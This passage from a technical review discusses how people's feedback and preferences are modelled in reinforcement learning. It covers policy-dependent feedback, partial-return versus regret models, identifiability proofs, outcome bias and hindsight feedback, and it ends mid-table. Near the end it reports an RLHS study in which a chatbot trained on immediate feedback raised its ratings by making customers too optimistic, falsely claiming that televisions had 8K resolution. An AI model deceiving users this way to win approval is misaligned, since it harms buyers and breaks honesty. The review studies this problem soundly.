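A stronger rival explanation is that people judge anything more kindly after seeing something worse. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020, *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*) asked 900 online participants to rate recordings of programs playing video games, on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent". In all three games tested, participants who had just watched a weak program rated the same play higher than those who had just watched a medium-skilled one, and participants who had just watched an expert program rated it lower.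 The participants weren't teaching anyone, so they had no reason to encourage improvement. This contrast effect could also explain MacGlashan and colleagues' main result, but it predicts the harshest ratings after the good dog, which they didn't find.

The cause matters little for COACH without an eligibility trace, because leniency that depends only on what happened before the action acts as another baseline and cancels on average. It does not cancel for a reward maximizer. Ramesh and colleagues simulated teachers whose rewards shrank as a program's best score rose. With exponential shrinking, the program's average score in the game Breakout fell from 24.2 to 0.4 or less. A linear reduction halfway through training raised it to 40.9, so the effect depends heavily on how the rewards shrink.

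### A true advantage or only its sign?

A learner's true advantages average to zero over the actions it takes. For example, a learner that goes right 95% of the time has an advantage of 0.11 for each step right and −2.11 for each step left. A teacher who gives only the sign of the advantage, +1 or −1, gives this learner an average of +0.9 per step.

The difference matters for loops. For the coin-tossing learner, a step right from cell 3 has an advantage of +5 and the step back from cell 4 has an advantage of −7. The total is −2, which is also the corridor's own reward for those two steps. The two totals match for any loop if the task has no randomness or discounting and the policy stays the same, because the state values cancel. True advantages therefore can't give a loop a positive total unless the task's own rewards do. Ho and colleagues' teachers did create loops with a positive total,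 and they still praised correct steps after seven perfect days, when the advantage of a correct step was zero. Together with the punishment of the steady dog, this suggests that improvement influences people's feedback, and may even change its sign, but that people don't report the size of an advantage.

A learner may need only the sign of the feedback, not its size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) combined COACH with a neural network and limited feedback to −1, 0 and +1, so each signal gave only the direction of the update. The program learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from raw images with 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. COACH's convergence proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires feedback equal to the action's value minus a baseline, and the sign alone doesn't give that amount. The program also stores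 feedback and reuses it later. It corrects for changes in how likely it is to choose each action, but the stored feedback still compares the action with the behaviour of an older, less skilled version of the learner.

Later evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy is suggestive. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that, in two of three simulated tasks, people scored similar behaviour quite differently over the course of training. It attributes this to people rewarding exploration early on and expecting results later, but inconsistent scores alone don't establish that standards rose. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), concludes from MacGlashan and colleagues' work that such feedback isn't an ordinary reward and that an advantage represents it better. The dog experiment is stronger evidence that the feedback isn't an ordinary reward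 than that an advantage represents it better.

A teacher can reward improvement only if she notices it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can tell that their feedback improved a policy. Showing the teacher two behaviours at once is one way to rely less on her memory of past behaviour.

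## Pairwise preferences: rewards collected or quality of decisions

An annotator who compares two recorded segments needs a standard for deciding which is better. Since 2017, most researchers have assumed that she adds up the rewards in each segment and tends to choose the larger sum. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that she instead judges how good the decisions in each segment were.

### Adding up the rewards in a clip

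The partial-return preference model, which Christiano and colleagues made standard, scores each segment in the choice rule by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. The model doesn't discount later rewards, so it assumes the annotator is indifferent to when rewards occur within a segment. It also ignores everything before and after the segment.

One of Christiano and colleagues' own results fits this assumption badly. In the video game Enduro, a driver has to pass other cars, which random play rarely manages. Simulated annotators that preferred the clip with more points taught the learner little, because they had no preference between two clips without points. Human annotators tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and learners trained on their answers did better than a standard learner that received the game's real score. Christiano and colleagues describe this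 as people "shaping" the reward, but people who only added up points would have had no reason to favour progress that hadn't yet scored.

### Regret, with and without chance

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The second car loses some reward for the scrape, while the first has lost none by the time its clip ends. An annotator who judges by partial return would therefore prefer the first clip, even though that car is about to crash.

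Regret takes account of what the car could expect before and after. For a single step whose result doesn't depend on chance, it is

$$\text{regret}_d = V^*(s_t) - \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Summing this over a segment gives the formula used for the three walks in the corridor. The second car begins in a terrible position and ends in a safe one, so it has the lower regret despite the scrape.

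When the outcome of a step depends on chance, the formula above can give different regrets for the same correct decision. Suppose that cell 4 of the corridor is icy, so that a step right succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the learner where it is. The learner now needs two attempts on average, so $V^*(4) = -2$. A successful step has a regret of −2 − (−1 + 0) = −1, and a slip has a regret of −2 − (−1 − 2) = +1.

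Knox and colleagues therefore add a term for luck to each step, which is the difference between how things turned out and what the action was worth on average:

$$\text{luck} = \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big] - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$$

This is +1 for the successful step and −1 for the slip, so both now have a regret of 0. In general, the bracket cancels and leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

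The regret preference model uses negated regret as the score in the choice rule. If regret is not corrected for luck, this score is the change in expected return. Knox and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected version would suit annotators who judge by outcomes.

Partial return and regret sometimes predict the same preferences. As *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains, the start value cancels when both segments begin in the same state. If both segments also finish the task and the task involves no randomness, the end values are zero and the two models make the same predictions. They differ most for short clips from tasks where the reward is the same at every step until the end, such as chess or a race to a goal.

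### Which preferences reveal the best policy?

Before testing people, Knox and colleagues asked how much a learner could infer from each kind of preference. They imagined an annotator who followed a preference model exactly and compared every pair of segments of a given length infinitely often. A learner then looked for the reward function and discount factor that best fit her answers under the same model. The preference model is identifiable if the learned reward function and discount factor always have the same set of optimal policies as the true ones.

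The proof that regret is identifiable has four steps:

1. The true reward function reproduces all of the annotator's choice probabilities, and only functions that do so reach the lowest possible loss. The best-fitting function therefore implies the same probability for every pair.
2. The annotator chooses the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and chooses evenly when the regrets are equal. Her choice probabilities therefore rank all segments by regret, and this ranking is the same for the true and the fitted function.
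3. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. Such segments exist from every state, so they share first place in the ranking.
4. An action is optimal in a state exactly when it occurs there in one of these top segments. The true and the fitted function therefore agree on the optimal actions in every state, and so on the best policies.

In the original corridor, the learner heads right until it finishes in all of the top two-step segments, so it can conclude that right is the best action everywhere. The proof uses only the order of the segments, so it holds whether the annotator is noisy or error-free. The proof doesn't recover the reward function, because many reward functions make going right optimal.

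### What partial return leaves open

For partial return, Knox and colleagues found three situations in which even unlimited preferences don't determine the best policies.

An annotator who compares segments by reward and never makes mistakes reveals which segment has more reward but not how much more. Suppose a learner can finish a task in one step with a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −4, for a total of −8, and worse if each has a reward of −6, for a total of −12. An annotator who compares single steps by reward prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases. A noisy annotator would choose the exit about 2 times in 1,000 in the first case and 18 in the second. The learner would have to infer the best policy from how often she errs, and her errors would need to follow the logistic formula. If she compared steps by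 regret instead, she would prefer the first step of the detour in the first case and the exit in the second. The same problem with comparing rewards arises with gambles, since a noiseless annotator prefers winning to playing safe however small the prize is.

Noise doesn't help in tasks that can last for different numbers of steps. If we add 2 to every reward in the corridor, each step has a reward of +1 and the partial return of every two-step segment rises from −2 to +2. The differences between segments stay the same, so the preferences do too, even though the best policy is now to avoid cell 5 forever. Preferences based on regret do change. At a discount factor of 0.9, wandering forever is worth 10 and entering cell 5 is worth 1, so the last step of segment A has a regret of 9.

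Many researchers avoid this problem by giving every attempt the same length. Christiano and colleagues did so for another reason: the end of an attempt can reveal what the task is. They also shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero, because the comparisons didn't determine their overall level. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed lengths are popular partly because partial return does badly without them. They ask researchers to state what such choices assume about the best policy.

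Their own remedy is to include segments that finish early and to fix the reward after the end at zero. Suppose a learner in the original corridor steps from cell 4 into cell 5 and stays there for the second step. Its partial return is −1, which is better than segment A's −2. If each step before the end had a reward of +1 instead, its partial return would be worse, at 1 against 2. Preferences between such segments therefore show whether extra steps are good or bad. However, the remedy assumes that people see no value in the time after the task, which would be wrong if finishing early freed a robot for other useful work.

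Finally, one-step segments contain no information about the discount factor. Suppose a learner can take a reward of 1 now, or take nothing now and receive 3 on the next step. Waiting is better at a discount factor of 0.9, where it is worth 2.7, but worse at 0.3, where it is worth 0.9. An annotator who compares single steps by their reward sees rewards of 1, 0 and 3 at either discount factor. This matters less in practice because researchers usually choose the discount factor themselves, though they can't use these preferences to check their choice.

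These proofs concern an ideal annotator, so they give us reason to hope that people judge by regret. We need experiments to find out whether they do.

### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a game in which a delivery van moves one cell at a time on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the game. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin adds $1 and a roadblock subtracts $1.

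The participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, learned these amounts from written instructions and practice drives. Their goal was to make as much money as possible. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Of the 143 participants, Knox and colleagues excluded 58 after a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring at least once to hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences, not counting "can't tell" answers.

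Because the amounts were known, the researchers could calculate every segment's partial return and regret. For each model, they fitted only an overall scale for the rewards and measured the loss on held-out answers. They also fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the start value, the partial return and the end value. The table shows these weights rescaled so that the largest is 1.

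| Model | Start value | Partial return | End value | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, although neither predicted them very well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.57 for the answer a participant gave, compared with 0.54 for partial return and 0.5 for chance. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because no model can score below 0.69 on an answer of "same". Partial return achieved about half of the fitted weights' improvement over chance, and regret achieved about five sixths. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any of the models.

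A separate test supports the idea that state values influence preferences. The researchers grouped segment pairs by their difference in partial return, so that partial return couldn't explain why answers varied within a group. Within these groups, participants tended to prefer the segment whose state value rose more from start to end (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

One result from the fitted weights fits regret less well. People gave the end of a segment nearly its full weight but the start only about half. Knox and colleagues rightly note that this is closer to regret than to partial return. But it is about equally close to regret and to reward plus end value, which gives the start no weight. If the same weights applied to the corridor, an annotator would prefer segment A to segment B with probability 0.78 and A to C with probability 0.57. Regret predicts 0.5 for the second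 pair.

### From preferences to policies

Researchers collect preferences to train a learner, so Knox and colleagues also compared the policies that each model produced. Fitting a reward function by regret is harder than fitting it by partial return, because regret depends on the best policy for the reward function that is still being fitted. Each change to that function can change the best policy and therefore the regret of every segment.

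The researchers prepared 70 policies in advance to avoid solving the game again after every change. For each policy, they calculated the expected amount of each kind of cost and income from every cell. The value of a policy under any candidate reward function is a weighted sum of these amounts, and the highest value among the 70 approximates the optimal value. They removed every policy that was optimal for the true reward function so that the learner wouldn't already have the answer.

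A score of 0 means random driving and 1 means optimal driving. When the 1,812 preferences were divided into at most ten sets, both models always produced policies that scored above 0.9, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model's policies scored above 0.9 more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant for most of the set sizes tested, but not for the smallest (p = 0.076).

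The researchers had already helped partial return in this comparison by collecting a second round of data, which included segments that end early. They did so because partial return had scored −12.7 with only the first 1,437 preferences, far worse than random driving, while regret scored 0.999. When they removed only the pairs with early-ending segments from the full data, partial return's score fell back to −12.7. The theoretical problem with tasks of variable length therefore also appeared in real data. This result is evidence about what a partial-return learner can extract from people's answers, but it adds no evidence about how people judge.

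Knox and colleagues also generated 100 delivery maps with varying rewards and had each model learn from simulated preferences that followed it exactly. With three preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies on 51 maps and the partial return model on 41. With 3,000 preferences, the regret model did so on 96 maps and the partial return model on 91. Regret preferences therefore seem modestly more informative, even in ordinary amounts.

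In a further test, the learner assumed a different preference model from the one that generated the preferences. Assuming regret when the preferences followed partial return gave worse results than assuming partial return when they followed regret, so a regret learner may do worse when people depart from its assumptions. Knox and colleagues reply that people don't appear to follow partial return, but people don't follow regret exactly either.

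### How much can one game establish?

The participants knew what everything was worth, whereas annotators usually have only a general idea of what good behaviour looks like. Knox and colleagues describe this as a common experimental design, in which people learn an objective hidden from the algorithm and researchers check whether the algorithm recovers it. They needed a known objective to calculate regret. However, the participants had practised the game and knew that only the final amount of money mattered, which may have encouraged them to think ahead. Knox and colleagues expect that training and interface design can influence how people judge.

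The study also covered only one small map. In the first round, the researchers chose many pairs because the two models disagree on them. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but the difference in loss would probably be smaller for clips chosen at random. Knox and colleagues call for tests in other domains and with neural networks. They accept that calculating regret takes a lot of computation in complex tasks, but point out that methods for inferring rewards from demonstrations had the same difficulty at first and have since made great progress.

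The regret model also assumes that annotators can recognize optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues reply that they designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would usually be hard to find, and regret still predicted preferences better. This answers the objection for tasks where annotators are only mildly unsure what the best behaviour is, but not for tasks where they can't tell a serious mistake from a good move.

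The main limit is that these data can't separate regret from the change in expected return. Each move in the delivery game always has the same result, so the luck term is zero at every step and the two quantities are identical for every segment. The preferences are good evidence that people consider where a segment starts and ends, but no evidence on whether people judge decisions or outcomes, for example whether they would approve of buying a lottery ticket because it won.

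### Algorithms built on regret

The cost of calculating regret at first confined it to small grids. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed this obstacle with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the learner earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability with which the optimal policy chooses it:

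$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. A segment's score becomes the sum of these logarithms, so the algorithm can fit the policy directly to the preferences, without a reward function or trial and error. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, which also rules out adding a constant to every score.

Hejna and colleagues proved that the method finds the optimal policy from unlimited preferences that follow regret. Their proof relies in part on the earlier identifiability result. On a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, the method matched methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. The speed is a practical argument for the regret model, but they rely on the delivery study for the claim that people judge by regret.

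Regret has since become a standard alternative to partial return. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls the two the mainstream preference models and uses both. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models, on the grounds that people compare what happened with what could have happened. Many systems still assume partial return, and in 2023 Knox and colleagues asked what these systems learn if people's preferences actually follow regret.

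### Whose future play does the annotator imagine?

Other researchers accept that annotators look beyond the clip but doubt that they imagine optimal play. *SP3O* argues that annotators may not know the optimal policy. In its model, they judge a segment by its rewards plus a rough estimate of the rewards the learner will collect afterward. In the corridor, an annotator watching a coin-tossing learner would then give segment A a score of −2 and segment C −16, because such a learner needs another 14 steps on average from cell 3. The two segments have equal regret. The experiments test how well an algorithm learns under this model, not whether people judge this way. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return also includes an estimate of later rewards, but it doesn't specify what behavior the estimate assumes.

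Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, still model preferences using advantage, but measure it against whatever policy the annotator imagines. The group includes Knox and Niekum, who helped propose the regret model. The paper's example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. An annotator judging by regret would prefer the cliff road, because an optimal driver wouldn't fall. Following that preference could be disastrous if the trained car drives imperfectly.

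They tested whether people's beliefs about a car affect their preferences, using three groups of 46 participants. Before comparing driving clips, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Each of the 15 pairs showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed detectably from the third, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. A video of a crash may make people more cautious about driving in general, though the participants' written comments suggest that it also lowered their opinion of this car. Under the original regret model, the videos shouldn't have affected people's choices, because the optimal policy was the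 same for everyone.

Assuming the learner's true level of skill isn't always best for annotators. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues made a learner take random actions at a fixed rate and varied the rate that the simulated annotator assumed. When half the learner's actions were random, its average return was −7.4 if the annotator assumed the correct rate and −8.5 if the annotator assumed perfect play. When a tenth were random, assuming perfect play was better, with an average return of 3.1 compared with 1.5. Dandekar and colleagues also note that perfect play is the right assumption if preferences are unlimited and free of noise and the learner can behave optimally. These conditions are close to those of the identifiability proof.

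*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) identifies a related problem in the learning algorithm. If the algorithm assumes that every recorded segment came from optimal behaviour, it will attribute a poor outcome to chance when a poor policy caused it. The paper still models preferences using regret, but also gives the algorithm the policy that produced each segment.

### Judgements that depend on history

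Partial return and regret both add up one number per step, and that number doesn't depend on what happened earlier in the clip. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, question this because people watch a clip in order, so an early event can change how they see a later one. A few striking moments may also dominate the overall impression. Their model scores a segment as

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

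where the reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ on the whole clip. If all weights are 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, this is the ordinary sum.

The researchers trained a neural network of this form on real people's preferences and used its rewards to train simulated robots. In mazes, these robots scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for robots trained with rewards that ignored history and 59 for robots trained with the task's own reward. The network's rewards also led to higher scores than rewards that ignored history in walking and hopping tasks (84 compared with 62), but the scores were close in robot-arm tasks (75 and 73).

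Kim and colleagues also tested an older type of network whose rewards could depend on history, and it scored only 24 in the mazes. History alone therefore can't explain the results, and much of the improvement may come from the weights or the design of the new network. They also didn't compare their model with the regret model, so the results don't show that it describes people better than the regret model does.

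One way around the dispute is to have people compare whole attempts at a task instead of short clips. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) assume such comparisons in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, explicitly to reduce the harm from a wrong preference model. Partial return and regret predict the same preferences if the attempts start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. But whole attempts can take a long time to watch, and *SP3O* gives the example of drives that last for hours.

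## Predicted results, actual results and luck

An annotator who watches only a clip of an attempt has to guess how the attempt ended. "Outcome" can therefore mean what happened in the clip, what the annotator expects to follow, or what actually followed. In the icy version of the corridor, a step right from cell 4 succeeds only half the time. If a clip shows the learner stepping from cell 3 to cell 4, an annotator who counts only the clip scores it −1. One who adds what she expects to follow scores it −2 if she doesn't know about the ice and −3 if she does. One who waits for the end, and sees the learner slip three times before getting through, scores it −5.

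To find out whether people judge decisions or results, we need a task that, unlike the delivery game, involves luck.

### A gamble that separates decisions from results

Knox and colleagues use a task with a single choice. The safe action gives a reward of 0, and the risky one gives 11 or −10 with equal chance. The risky action's average reward is 0.5, so it is the right decision.

| | Risky, won | Safe | Risky, lost |
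|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 11 | 0 | −10 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Luck | +10.5 | 0 | −10.5 |
| Change in expected return | +10.5 | −0.5 | −10.5 |

An annotator who judges the decision ranks the gamble the same whether it wins or loses, and above the safe choice in both cases. Under the logistic choice rule, she prefers the lost gamble to the safe choice with probability 0.62. An annotator who judges the result ranks the won gamble first, the safe choice second and the lost gamble last, and she prefers the lost gamble to the safe choice with probability of about 0.00005.

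If the prize falls from 11 to 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the safe action becomes the better choice. The first annotator now ranks the safe action above both gambles. The second still ranks win, safe, loss, so unless she makes informative mistakes, her answers don't reveal whether the learner should gamble. Knox and colleagues explain this with a distinction from utility theory. A ranking of results gives only an ordinal utility, which records which result is better. Choosing between gambles requires a cardinal utility, which also records how much better it is.

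People may also fall between the two. The change in expected return is the optimal advantage plus luck, so we can give luck a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = A^* + w \cdot \text{luck}$$

The lost gamble scores $-10.5w$ and the safe action scores $-0.5$, so the lost gamble scores higher only if $w$ is below about 0.048. An annotator who gives luck just 5% of its full weight therefore prefers the safe action. When two decisions are nearly equal in quality but their results are far apart, a small weight on luck is enough to reverse a preference.

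### Adding the annotator's own forecast

Marklund and Van Roy drop the assumption that the annotator knows what will follow. Their bootstrapped return scores a segment of $T$ steps as

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $V$ is her own estimate of the rewards still to come, right or wrong. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid, and each step costs 1. Clip A costs 1 and ends at the left edge, while clip B costs 2 and makes progress towards the treasure. If the annotator thinks the left edge is a dead end, she prefers B. If she thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, she prefers A. She wants the same thing in both cases.

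Suppose one annotator knows the corridor and another wrongly believes that a step left from cell 1 leads straight into cell 5. The second annotator thinks cell 1 is one step from the goal, so she gives it a value of −1 instead of −4. By her values, segment B, from cell 3 to cell 1, scores −2 − 1 = −3, and segment C, from cell 1 to cell 3, scores −2 − 2 = −4. She prefers B with probability 0.73, whereas the first annotator prefers C with probability 0.88.

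A learner can still find out that both annotators want the goal reached quickly, by comparing clips that end in the same cell. One clip goes directly from cell 2 to cell 1, and the other goes from cell 2 to cell 3, back to cell 2, and then to cell 1. Each annotator gives cell 1 the same value in both clips, so that value cancels out. Both annotators prefer the shorter clip with probability 0.88, so the learner can infer that the two extra steps reduce the total reward by 2.

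A learner should respond differently to a preference that comes from a goal than to one that comes from a belief. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

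### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy justify the bootstrapped return with two axioms. The first is about whole futures, which go on forever and may involve chance. It requires the annotator's ranking of these futures to match their ranking by expected total reward, for some reward function, as the discount factor approaches 1. The future with the higher average reward per step ranks higher. If the averages are equal, the ranking depends on the rewards gained or lost before things settle down.

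The second axiom relates the annotator's preferences between clips to her preferences between whole futures. She imagines one continuation, made up of a policy and a transition rule, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the first followed by this continuation to the second followed by it. Under this continuation, the long-run share of time the learner spends in each state must not depend on how the clip ended.

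If both axioms hold, the Alignment Theorem guarantees that some reward function $r$ and end value $V$ reproduce her preferences between clips. It also guarantees that the $r$ in any such pair ranks whole futures as she does. The proof has four steps:

1. Let $r^*$ be a reward function that ranks futures as she does, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the continuation she imagines. Because the continuation forgets its start, $\bar r$ is the same after every clip.
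2. Subtract $\bar r$ from every reward. What remains after the clip now adds up to a finite total that depends only on the clip's last state. With this total as $V$, a clip and its continuation are worth $\sum_t (r^* - \bar r) + V(s_T)$. This is a bootstrapped return, which proves the first part.
3. Suppose another pair also reproduces her preferences. Among clips that end in the same state, the end values cancel, so both reward functions must agree on which steps are best and worst. To place any other step, compare a long clip that repeats it with a long clip that mixes best and worst steps. The mixture at which her preference changes shows where the step lies between the two extremes. The two reward functions can therefore differ only in scale and by a constant.
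4. Neither difference changes how a reward function ranks endless futures, so the second part follows.

Her beliefs affect only $V$ and the constant $\bar r$, not how much better one step is than another, so the learner can recover her goal even when her beliefs are false. But a learner that interprets her preferences as regret and assumes she knows the grid would attribute her liking for the left edge to a large reward there.

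### What the axioms demand of an annotator

The continuation must eventually stop depending on the state it starts from, because some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a car can crash and then receive less reward per step forever. By the first axiom, any clip that ends in a crash is worse than any clip that doesn't, however much reward the car collected beforehand. No finite end value can express this, since a long enough clip could always collect enough reward to outweigh it. The theorem therefore covers setbacks from which a learner recovers, or tasks that end in one common state, but not lasting damage that differs from clip to clip.

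An annotator who judges by partial return also violates the second axiom, even though her score is a bootstrapped return with $V = 0$. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two states, where a step from state 1 earns 1 and a step from state 2 earns −1. By partial return, a clip that goes from state 1 to state 2 scores 1, and a clip of no steps in state 1 scores 0. But both clips start in state 1, and the first contains the worst possible move from there, so no continuation could justify preferring it. The theorem applies again if every clip is followed by an imaginary state where nothing more is gained or lost.

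The requirement of a single continuation is harder to meet. An annotator who sees a car swerve may expect poor driving afterwards, and so imagine a different future for that clip than for a smooth one. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who revise their beliefs as they watch. They also propose adding a term for the start state, which the bootstrapped return ignores. Players in the delivery game gave the start state about half as much weight as the rewards, which is a reason to add the term.

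The third step of the proof also implicitly requires clips that repeat a single move many times. In the corridor, such a clip might show a learner moving right from cell 3 again and again without ever going back, which is impossible to record. The proof uses long mixtures of moves to determine how much better one move is than another when the annotator makes no mistakes. Marklund and Van Roy note that short clips are enough if the annotator's choices follow the logistic rule, but then the learner again depends on her errors having the right form.

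The researchers tested the method with two simulated annotators who wanted a robot to reach a corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other believed that the robot could pass through them and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered nearly the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards, and the delivery study collected only 1,812. Learning was slower when end values were larger and faster when both clips ended in the same cell. Because the simulated annotators chose by bootstrapped return, the experiment tests whether a learner can recover their goal, not whether people choose this way.

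### Do people judge decisions by their results?

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people can ignore luck when they are told the odds. Twenty students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated his physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average if they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 if they read that the man had died. Across all matched cases, decisions were rated 0.70 points higher when they turned out well (p < 0.001). Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven also gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

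Another of their experiments resembled Knox and colleagues' gamble. Forty people rated choices between a certain sum and a chance of a larger one, on a scale from −30 to 30. The raters were told that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that the person choosing knew no more than they did. When the person turned down a gamble, the raters also learned what it would have paid.

| Choice and result | $200 for certain, or 80% chance of $300 | $100 for certain, or 50% chance of $200 |
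|---|---|---|
| Gambled and won | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Gambled and lost | −6.5 | −8.9 |
| Took the certain sum; gamble would have lost | 15.1 | 18.1 |
| Took the certain sum; gamble would have won | 9.3 | 12.4 |

If people rated only the decision, the first two rows would match, and so would the last two. Across the four choices in the experiment, winning raised the rating of a gamble by 9.9 points on average. The result of a gamble that nobody took made a difference of 5.0 points. This second effect is hard to explain under any of the candidate readings, because none of them includes the reward the learner would have received by acting differently.

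In another experiment, students seemed to trust lucky people more. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a partner who twice chose a deck of cards for both of them to draw from. A red card won them $20 each. In one version, the partner chose a deck of unknown composition first and an ordinary deck second. When both cards won, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose again and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. But the losing partner had the better reason to switch decks, since a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards.

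Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 online participants, each of whom read only one version. On the same scale, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. These effects are large (standardized differences of 1.10 and 0.77), perhaps because participants could not see that only the outcome varied, but they come from a single scenario. The paper also cites evidence from outside the laboratory, such as a finding that basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow and uninformative one.

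The replication gives some reason to doubt that "bias" is the right word. Most participants thought they *should* take the outcome into account, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale, and only 44 leaned towards ignoring it. Those 44 still rated decisions higher when they succeeded (1.71 against 0.96, p = 0.03), so "bias" seems right for them. The others may have had a different standard for a good decision, but they were asked about this after learning the outcome, which may have influenced their answers.

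Taking results into account is also reasonable when the judge knows less than the person who decided. Baron and Hershey themselves note that if we know nothing else about a decision, a bad result is evidence that it was a bad one. Annotators are often in this position, since they rarely know the odds a robot faced or what its sensors detected. An annotator who marks down a robot for dropping a cup may be inferring that its grip was poor.

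These experiments are good evidence that results influence judgement, but not that people judge by results alone. In the replication, participants still rated the decision to operate as more correct than incorrect when the operation had failed. A weight on luck somewhere between 0 and 1 describes them better than either extreme. They also rated single decisions described in words, and comparing two clips may be different. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* collected preferences between clips in a task with chance, and found that changing the question's wording shifted people's answers towards regret. The weight on luck is therefore unlikely to be a fixed trait.

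### Feedback before and after the consequences

The bootstrapped return allows for false beliefs, but it assumes that the learner's behaviour doesn't create them. A language model's reply can create false beliefs by shaping what the user expects to happen. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish foresight feedback, which people give based on the results they predict, from hindsight feedback, which they give after seeing the results. A chatbot that learns from foresight feedback can improve its ratings by making users too optimistic, and using hindsight feedback instead removes most of the benefit of doing so.

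Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. Their main test was an online shop with three products per customer. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

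A large language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, either immediately after the decision to buy or after learning how the purchase had turned out. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train each smaller model as the shop's chatbot. With immediate feedback and ordinary reinforcement learning, one of these models reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With hindsight feedback, its satisfaction was 0.41 and its utility was +0.18. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution she required, while the one trained on hindsight feedback correctly told her that none did.

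Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, assigning 10 people to each chatbot in each of 10 shopping scenarios. Each participant was given a required feature, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

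| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
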